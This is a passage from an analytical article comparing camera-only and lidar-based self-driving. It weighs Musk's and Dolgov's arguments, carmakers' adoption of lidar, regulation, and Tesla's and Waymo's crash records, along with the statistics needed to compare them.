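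A larger fleet doesn't help with garage visits, though, or with the limited time of a company's best engineers. Karpathy considered their attention important, and money can't always replace it. If a camera network is improving quickly, the time its developers spend on lidar faults slows that improvement. How much the delay matters depends on whether lidar fixes errors that the camera team could soon have fixed anyway.

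### Data from cars already sold

Cheap cameras also helped Tesla collect data, because every car has them and millions of customers record driving for the company at little extra cost. According to Contrary Research, Teslas built since 2016 run the driving software in "shadow mode" while a person drives. The software predicts what it would have done, and large differences from what the driver did show which moments are worth studying. Contrary Research estimates that this gives Tesla access to about 50 billion miles a year, compared with the 71 million miles in total that Waymo had driven without a human driver by March 2025.

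The difference matters most for rare events. If a particular kind of accident scene appears once in every 10 million miles, Tesla's fleet would encounter about 5,000 of them in a year. Waymo would have encountered about seven in its first 71 million miles, and about 20 a year at its pace in mid-2026. Training a network to handle a situation from seven examples is very hard, so Tesla's larger fleet is an advantage. That advantage also depended on price, because at $12,300 per car, equipping 1.5 million cars a year with Waymo's sensors would have cost about $18 billion more than using Tesla's.

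According to Contrary Research, the AI journalist Timothy Lee gives several reasons why Tesla's large volume of data may be less useful than it seems. The recordings contain no measured distances. Drivers also take over from Tesla's software for reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as stopping for a rest, so a recorded intervention isn't always evidence of an error.

Lee's other objection concerns learning by imitation. In 2011, researchers trained software to play a racing game by copying a person who mostly kept the car in the middle of the track. The software made small mistakes that took it towards the edge, where it had few examples to copy, so it made larger mistakes and eventually left the track. More miles of competent human driving would not fully solve this, because good drivers rarely get into such positions. But fifty billion miles contain many near misses, and developers can also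 use simulation to train driving software to recover, as Waymo does.

Carmakers can now collect lidar data on a similar scale, so they no longer have to choose between a large fleet and one that measures distance directly. In the first nine months of 2026, Hesai delivered about 1.48 million driver-assistance lidars and RoboSense about 867,000. Some cars carry several, but that is enough for well over a million cars. The data is split among many competing companies, and it is unclear how much each one uploads.

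### Which carmakers have moved

Most Chinese carmakers are adding lidar. Hesai had won contracts with all ten of China's largest carmakers by the end of 2025 and was moving into cars that cost less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to its annual report, *2025 年度報告* (2026). Hesai (2025) announced that its two biggest driver-assistance customers had chosen its lidars for all their 2026 models. Li Auto now offers up to four lidars on its L6, which costs about 250,000 yuan, according to Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. RoboSense had contracts for 197 models by the end of September, and 91 of them had entered production.

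Foreign carmakers are moving more slowly, and often through their Chinese businesses. Hesai has contracts with Volkswagen's joint ventures in China and with GAC Toyota, Toyota's joint venture there. It also lists Cadillac and an unnamed top European carmaker as customers for its most capable units. Its Level 3 driving project with Mercedes-Benz remains on schedule, according to 刘 (2026), *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. The same article reports that several carmakers cut their 2026 sales targets, which reduced Hesai's deliveries. The cuts reflect a weak car market rather than a turn against lidar.

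These announcements come from companies that sell lidar and have an incentive to publicise new contracts, while lost customers get less attention. RoboSense disclosed that one major carmaker and one large parts supplier suspended cooperation with it from early 2025, but did not name them or give a reason. XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker that had used lidar for years, left it out of the P7+ saloon it launched in late 2024 and relied mainly on cameras.

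Volvo's case is closer to Karpathy's warning about suppliers. Volvo made a Luminar lidar standard on its EX90 electric SUV, then dropped it for the 2026 model year, saying it wanted to limit its supply-chain risk. Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025. A carmaker that had designed its roofline and software around one supplier's sensor could not easily switch to another's. Using lidar can therefore commit a carmaker to more than the price of the sensor, though Volvo's decision is little evidence of whether lidar improves driving.

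Rivian, an American electric carmaker, plans to put lidar in employees' R2 SUVs in late 2026 and in customers' cars in 2027, and has told investors that each sensor now costs it a few hundred dollars (Castillo, 2026, *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along*). Rivian will also use data from these cars to train the software for cars without lidar, much as the Cornell group proposed in 2018. R2s already sold without lidar will not get it later.

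Castillo, who owns two Rivians, expects the company to drop lidar eventually. He argues that his cars already drive well on motorways with cameras and radar, and he shares Musk's worry about conflicting sensor readings. His experience is with supervised hands-free driving, a much easier test than the eyes-off driving for which Rivian wants lidar.

### What regulators require

Two major safety rules set tests for a car to pass but let the manufacturer choose the sensors, so neither requires lidar or any other second kind of sensor. The American rule on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without constant supervision, specifies what the system must detect and how far ahead. NHTSA's investigation of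 Tesla has not led to an order to add radar or lidar.

Dolphin Research expects Chinese Level 3 regulation in 2027 to lead carmakers to replace a single forward lidar with one long-range unit and several short-range ones. This is a forecast of how carmakers will choose to comply, and a company that could meet the same standard with cameras would save $350 to $1,000 per car, by the analysts' estimates.

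## Tesla's case, Waymo's case and the safety record on the road

A forward lidar now costs about $200 and the main safety rules do not require one, so the case for leaving it out depends on whether a car can drive safely without it. Tesla argues that people manage to drive using their eyes, while Waymo argues that a camera-only car stops getting safer too early. Both companies also point to their records. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and Tesla's had driven about 2 million by the end of September.

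### Musk's argument from human vision

In April 2019, Musk told Tesla's investors that lidar was "a fool's errand" and that lidars were "expensive sensors that are unnecessary", in remarks that Fortune (2025) quotes. Lidar is no longer expensive. Whether it is unnecessary depends on an argument that Musk and Tesla have made in several versions, which runs roughly like this:

1. People drive by sight, with two eyes and a brain.
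2. Engineers designed roads for people who drive by sight.
3. Cameras record at least as much as eyes do.
4. A neural network trained on enough video can do what a driver's brain does with those images.
5. Cameras and a good enough network can therefore drive a car.

Musk added that a car has to solve vision anyway, and that lidar is worthless once it has. He did not object to lidar in general, and his rocket company, SpaceX, had developed its own to dock a capsule with the space station.

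People drive mainly by sight. They also feel the car slide and hear sirens, but cheap motion sensors and microphones can replace those senses. Cameras are indispensable because traffic lights, signs, lane markings and brake lights all depend on colour or brightness. This is a weaker reason to think that cameras are sufficient, because many hazards, such as a ladder lying in the road or a pedestrian in a dark coat, are not designed to be noticed by drivers.

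### Cameras against eyes

A healthy eye can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart at the centre of its gaze, so a camera needs roughly 60 pixels per degree to match it. KITTI's cameras had about 13. Tesla's newer cameras have about 5 megapixels, or some 2,900 columns, which gives 58 pixels per degree across a 50° view but only 24 across a 120° view. The eye is this sharp over only about two degrees, so a driver has to keep moving it and misses things while looking elsewhere, whereas a car's cameras cover every direction at once.

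Eyes cope with difficult light better than a car's cameras do. They adapt from moonlight to full sun, and a driver can lower the visor or lean sideways to see past a smear on the windscreen. The cameras can't move, and a smear directly in front of a small lens can cover most of its view.

The comparison with human drivers helps Tesla most on distance. A driver's eyes are about 6.5 cm apart, and in good conditions people can detect a difference of around 20 seconds of arc (0.0001 radians) between the two views. The stereo formula, with angles instead of pixels, gives a distance error of *Z*²·δ*θ*/*b*, where δ*θ* is that angle and *b* is the distance between the eyes. At 50 m the error is about 3.7 m, more than twice the 1.6 m that KITTI's stereo cameras get with a quarter-pixel error. People drive safely most of the time even though they judge distance much less accurately than a lidar measures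 it.

They can do this partly because braking depends on the time left before a collision, which an image reveals without any distance. If the car ahead is *w* pixels wide and its image grows by Δ*w* pixels in a time Δ*t*, the time left is

*w* · Δ*t* / Δ*w*

A car 50 m ahead, getting closer at 20 m/s, appears 26.0 pixels wide in KITTI's camera and 27.0 pixels wide a tenth of a second later. The formula gives 2.4 seconds to contact, which is correct for the remaining 48 m. If the software misjudges the growth by up to a quarter of a pixel, the estimate can fall anywhere between about 2.0 and 3.1 seconds, though watching for longer narrows the range. At 150 m the image grows by only 0.12 pixels in a tenth of a second, less than half of the quarter-pixel error. Like every other way of getting distance from images, the method therefore works best at short range and with sharp cameras.

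### Computing in the car and in the brain

Estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The computer that Tesla presented at the 2019 investor event could do 1.4 × 10¹⁴, and its successors are faster. The estimates vary so widely, and the two kinds of operation differ so much, that the comparison is inconclusive.

Knowledge is harder to compare than speed. A learner driver may need only 50 hours of practice, but starts with at least 16 years' experience of how children, dogs and rolling balls behave. Tesla hopes to make up for its software's lack of that experience with video from millions of cars. Video contains much of the same knowledge, and camera networks have improved enormously since 2018, so it would be rash to rule out their catching up with human drivers.

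Human drivers show that some system with two eyes can drive, but Musk also needs to show that a network trained on video and small enough to run in a car will drive as well, and that leaving out lidar is the quickest way to build such a system. Lidar can be unnecessary in principle and still make the job much easier.

Musk's claim that lidar is worthless once a car has solved vision conflates recognising an object with locating it. On the TruckDrive motorway recordings, an image detector still found many of the vehicles 150 to 250 m away, but a camera-based 3D detector could locate hardly any of them. Human drivers have the same difficulty at that range and usually respond by watching for longer or slowing down.

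### Whether human performance is the right target

In the five cities where Waymo publishes its record, human-driven vehicles are involved in about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles on comparable streets. American roads as a whole have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

Poor eyesight causes few of human drivers' crashes. A federal survey of American crashes from 2005 to 2007 traced 41% to recognition errors, mainly inattention and failing to look, and 33% to decisions such as driving too fast. Alcohol plays a part in roughly 30% of American road deaths. A car that sees no better than a person but never drinks, texts or falls asleep could be much safer than the average driver, which strengthens Tesla's case for relying on cameras.

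The average human driver is a low bar for a robotaxi, however, because the driver it replaces is usually sober. Waymo also compares its software in simulation with an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This standard is more useful for the sensor debate because it removes the advantage any computer gains by paying attention, leaving sight, judgement and reaction speed to be compared.

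### Dolgov's argument for a ceiling

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, responded to the human-vision argument in a talk to start-up founders in August 2026, which Electrek quotes in *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short*. He accepts that "Humans of course can drive with just eyes", and calls cameras a very reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching a human. But he says that if a company wants a driverless car to be far safer than people, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

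Dolgov reasons in terms of what engineers call nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth and, in his experience, takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. A company may choose a technology that improves fast at first because it makes the best demonstration, assume the progress will continue, and then stall before reaching the reliability a driverless car needs.

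Adding nines is hard for lidar cars too, so the argument depends on the ceiling. A simple model shows how a ceiling could arise. Suppose a camera car's software mistakes cause 8 injury crashes per million miles, and this number halves every year. Suppose also that some crashes happen at a constant rate because the cameras recorded too little for any software to prevent them. All the figures in the table are invented, and the columns give the total crash rate per million miles for three levels of these unavoidable crashes.

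| Years of improvement | No unavoidable crashes | 0.5 unavoidable | 2 unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars have 0.67. A camera-only car with 2 unavoidable crashes per million miles would beat the average human driver's rate but never match Waymo's. With 0.5 unavoidable crashes, it would fall below Waymo's present rate in the sixth year. Progress would look much the same in both cases for the first two years, so fast early improvement can't rule out a minimum crash rate, though such a minimum doesn't matter if it is low enough.

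Dolgov's evidence is a set of scenes from Waymo's own cars. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera shows almost nothing while the lidar shows a pedestrian at the roadside. In other scenes, people climb over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chase dogs across an unlit street. He also described a car that used its other sensors to get back to the depot after catching a tree branch its wipers couldn't remove. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai makes the same point, saying, "The AI can only make sense of what it sees." Axios also reports that Waymo found visibility far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any of them missing.

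These examples show that cameras miss some people whom lidar detects, but not how often that leads to a crash, so we can't tell from them where the ceiling is. To find it, Waymo would have to train the best camera-only version of its software that it could and estimate its crash rate, and neither executive gave such a figure. A car can also lower its ceiling by slowing down or refusing to drive in dust, though that makes the service somewhat less useful. Lidar has a ceiling too, for instance in thick fog.

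Dolgov's argument about cost is stronger. Waymo is on its sixth generation of hardware, and he says each has been drastically cheaper than the last, so a company that rejects a sensor because of its price is betting on "a number that has a fairly short shelf life". The fall in lidar's price from $75,000 to about $199 supports his argument.

Both companies have a stake in the debate. Waymo has spent nearly two decades building cars around its sensors, and Tesla has sold millions of cars without lidar to people who expected the cars to drive themselves one day.

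### Waymo's record

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in these five cities, and the table gives crashes per million miles. The service now covers 15 American cities, with about half a million paid trips a week, according to Electrek.

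| Kind of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 1.06 | 0.05 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires of every driverless operator. The human crash rates used for comparison come from police records in the same counties, and cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of street where Waymo's cars operate, excluding motorways. Busy districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights each area by the miles its cars drive there. It counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars adds one crash to each driver's record.

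NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to correct for this. The size of the correction is debatable, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The published percentages imply three serious crashes for Waymo, against about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true reduction, allowing for chance, could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

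The benchmark might favour Waymo because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars with fewer safety features. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, which could work against Waymo if its cars do more of their driving late at night, when crash rates are higher. These problems could change the percentages somewhat, but they seem unlikely to account for a fivefold difference in injuries.

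Waymo's advantage is larger in collisions at junctions than in rear-end collisions. It has had 15 injury crashes at junctions against an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Better sensors and attention help a car avoid hitting others, but do much less to stop a person from driving into the back of it.

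In the two best-known fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo, another vehicle hit the Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Lidar alone could not have prevented these errors, because a bus signals with flashing red lights and the software has to apply the rule for stopping. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that in its simulation an attentive human driver would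 have hit the child at about 14 mph.

### Tesla's record

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each, and reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had covered 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one crash every 57,000 miles.

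Tesla began removing the monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. By late July, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, but only 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Driverless mileage passed one million by 3 September, according to James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. By the end of September it was close to 3.2 million km, or about 2 million miles, according to 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. On 3 September Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car it designed as a robotaxi.

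The size of the robotaxi fleet is uncertain because Tesla doesn't publish it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice about a complaint that the robotaxis speed in school zones, estimates 1,000 vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that the agency counted every car Tesla had registered for the service in Texas, active or not. In June, volunteers who track the cars had counted only a few dozen. In its best week by late October, the fleet drove 558,000 miles. A thousand cars would have averaged only about 80 miles a day each, which is low for a taxi, so Lambert may well be right.

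In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's service still has a human driver and runs on FSD (Supervised), the same driver-assistance product it sells to customers.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's reports up to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a monitor in the car and 24 without one. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. The increase is not surprising, because mileage grew even faster.

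In July, Tesla's AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 driverless miles, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. The claim depends on what counts as "notable". Alvarez (2026) writes in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* that the two crashes reported between mid-June and mid-July both involved a person driving into a stationary Tesla with nobody aboard.

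Many of the other crashes were also minor. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes cars making contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, hitting a pothole at 5 mph, and driving across a pavement and off the kerb at 3 mph. But one low-speed crash in Austin put someone in hospital, and a Cybercab with a human supervisor hit a car at 53 mph in Florida, where injuries were listed as unknown.

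In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was driving. Motorhead found that in four of these the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the operator took over. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but the reports leave out takeovers that went well, so they don't show how risky takeovers are.

### What Tesla's crash count can support

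Twenty-four crashes in about 2 million driverless miles is a rate of 12 per million. That isn't comparable to the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, because most of the 24 crashes injured nobody. Headlines saying that Tesla's robotaxis crash several times as often as people have a similar problem, because driverless operators have to report small bumps that a human driver would rarely mention to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

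A fairer comparison is with Waymo at the same stage. Waymo's 2023 account of its first million driverless miles lists 20 contacts of any kind and no reported injuries. Tesla's rate is lower, although the reporting rules have since changed.

Injuries are the better measure, but there are very few of them. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that injured someone, which would be 0.5 per million miles. Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates in Austin would average about 6.5 injury crashes in 2 million miles, and would have one or none only about 1% of the time. The comparison favors Tesla, but its cars have often kept to outlying areas, where people also crash less. If the human rate there is 1.95 per million miles, as it is on Waymo's streets in Phoenix, an average driver would have one injury crash or none about 10% of the time over the same distance. One more injury crash, or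 a slightly different benchmark, would change the conclusion.

Tesla's supervised software has covered far more miles, but with a person ready to correct it. According to Motorhead, customers' cars using driver assistance had 950 crashes with airbag deployments between January and September 2026. Such crashes had risen by 186% in a year on city streets and by 160% on motorways, faster than the miles driven. 苏 reports that FSD subscriptions rose by 67% over roughly the same period. Drivers may be trusting the software more and using it on harder roads, so the rise in crashes doesn't show that the software got worse.

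### Why the difference is not a test of lidar

Waymo, which uses lidar, has a far stronger safety record than Tesla, but the two fleets differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to lidar.

Waymo's cars drive on streets the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A detailed map shows the car where to expect lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so it has less to work out from its sensors. Tesla relies much less on such maps. Its robotaxis have also driven in easier places and, at first, at easier times. According to Loynds, the Austin service used to stop at 11 p.m. but now runs all night. If a camera-only car drives only in good conditions, its record is weak evidence of how it would perform in the conditions where lidar is supposed to help.

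Tesla and Waymo also differ in how people help their cars. A monitor in the front seat prevents some crashes, so Tesla's early record understates how often its software would have crashed alone. Tesla's remote operators can steer the car, whereas Waymo's remote staff advise the car while it drives itself. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Crash reporting is uneven. Until at least February 2026, Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo and Zoox published theirs. Driver-assistance crashes, such as any in the Bay Area service, fall under a looser rule that covers only the more serious ones. Senator Markey's office argues that Tesla may miss some of the worst crashes in customers' cars, because a wrecked car may be unable to send its data. This concern matters less for robotaxis,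 because the operator will notice if a car is missing.

Waymo and Tesla differ in more than lidar. Waymo's cars also have radar, more cameras than Tesla's, and a system for cleaning their sensors. Waymo has carried the public without a driver since 2020, more than five years longer than Tesla. It could therefore keep a better safety record than Tesla for some time even if it removed its lidar or Tesla added lidar.

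### How many miles a comparison needs

Even with two perfectly matched fleets, measuring the rate of rare crashes takes a great deal of driving. If human drivers crash at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance that an average driver covers *N* miles without a crash is e^(−*λN*). This falls to about 5% when *λN* is 3, so a company needs about 3/*λ* miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its car crashes less often than the average human driver.

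Real cars do crash, and then the number is larger. Suppose the car's true crash rate is a fraction *r* of the human rate. To have an 80% chance of proving that it is safer, the company has to drive until human drivers would have had about

((1.645 + 0.842·√*r*) / (1 − *r*))²

crashes. That is 20 if the car crashes half as often as people and 144 if it crashes 20% less often. The table turns these into miles, with the human rates from Waymo's cities and a national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles.

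| Kind of crash | Miles needed with no crashes at all | Half as many as humans | 20% fewer than humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.8 million | 5 million | 38 million |
| Airbag deployed | 1.9 million | 12 million | 89 million |
| Serious injury or death | 14 million | 95 million | 690 million |
| Death | 250 million | 1.7 billion | 12 billion |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation in 2016, using a slightly lower death rate, and found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone.

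Waymo has driven enough miles to show that crashes involving its cars cause fewer serious injuries, because the reduction is so large. It hasn't driven enough to show that its cars reduce deaths. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. Two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, though neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault. The fleet now drives over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would need nearly seven more years to show that it halves the death rate, if it does.

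By September, Tesla had enough driverless miles to support some conclusions about injuries, but not about serious ones. At 558,000 miles a week, it would reach 14 million miles in about five months, which would be enough to judge serious injuries only if none occurred. These calculations also count all of a company's miles equally, even though its software changes every few weeks and it keeps moving into new cities.

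Isolating lidar's effect is harder still, because both fleets in the comparison would have few crashes. Suppose Waymo ran half its cars without lidar. If removing lidar doubled their injury crash rate, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, each half of the fleet would need to drive about 28 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it raised the rate by a tenth, each half would need about 1.9 billion miles, seven times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a driver.
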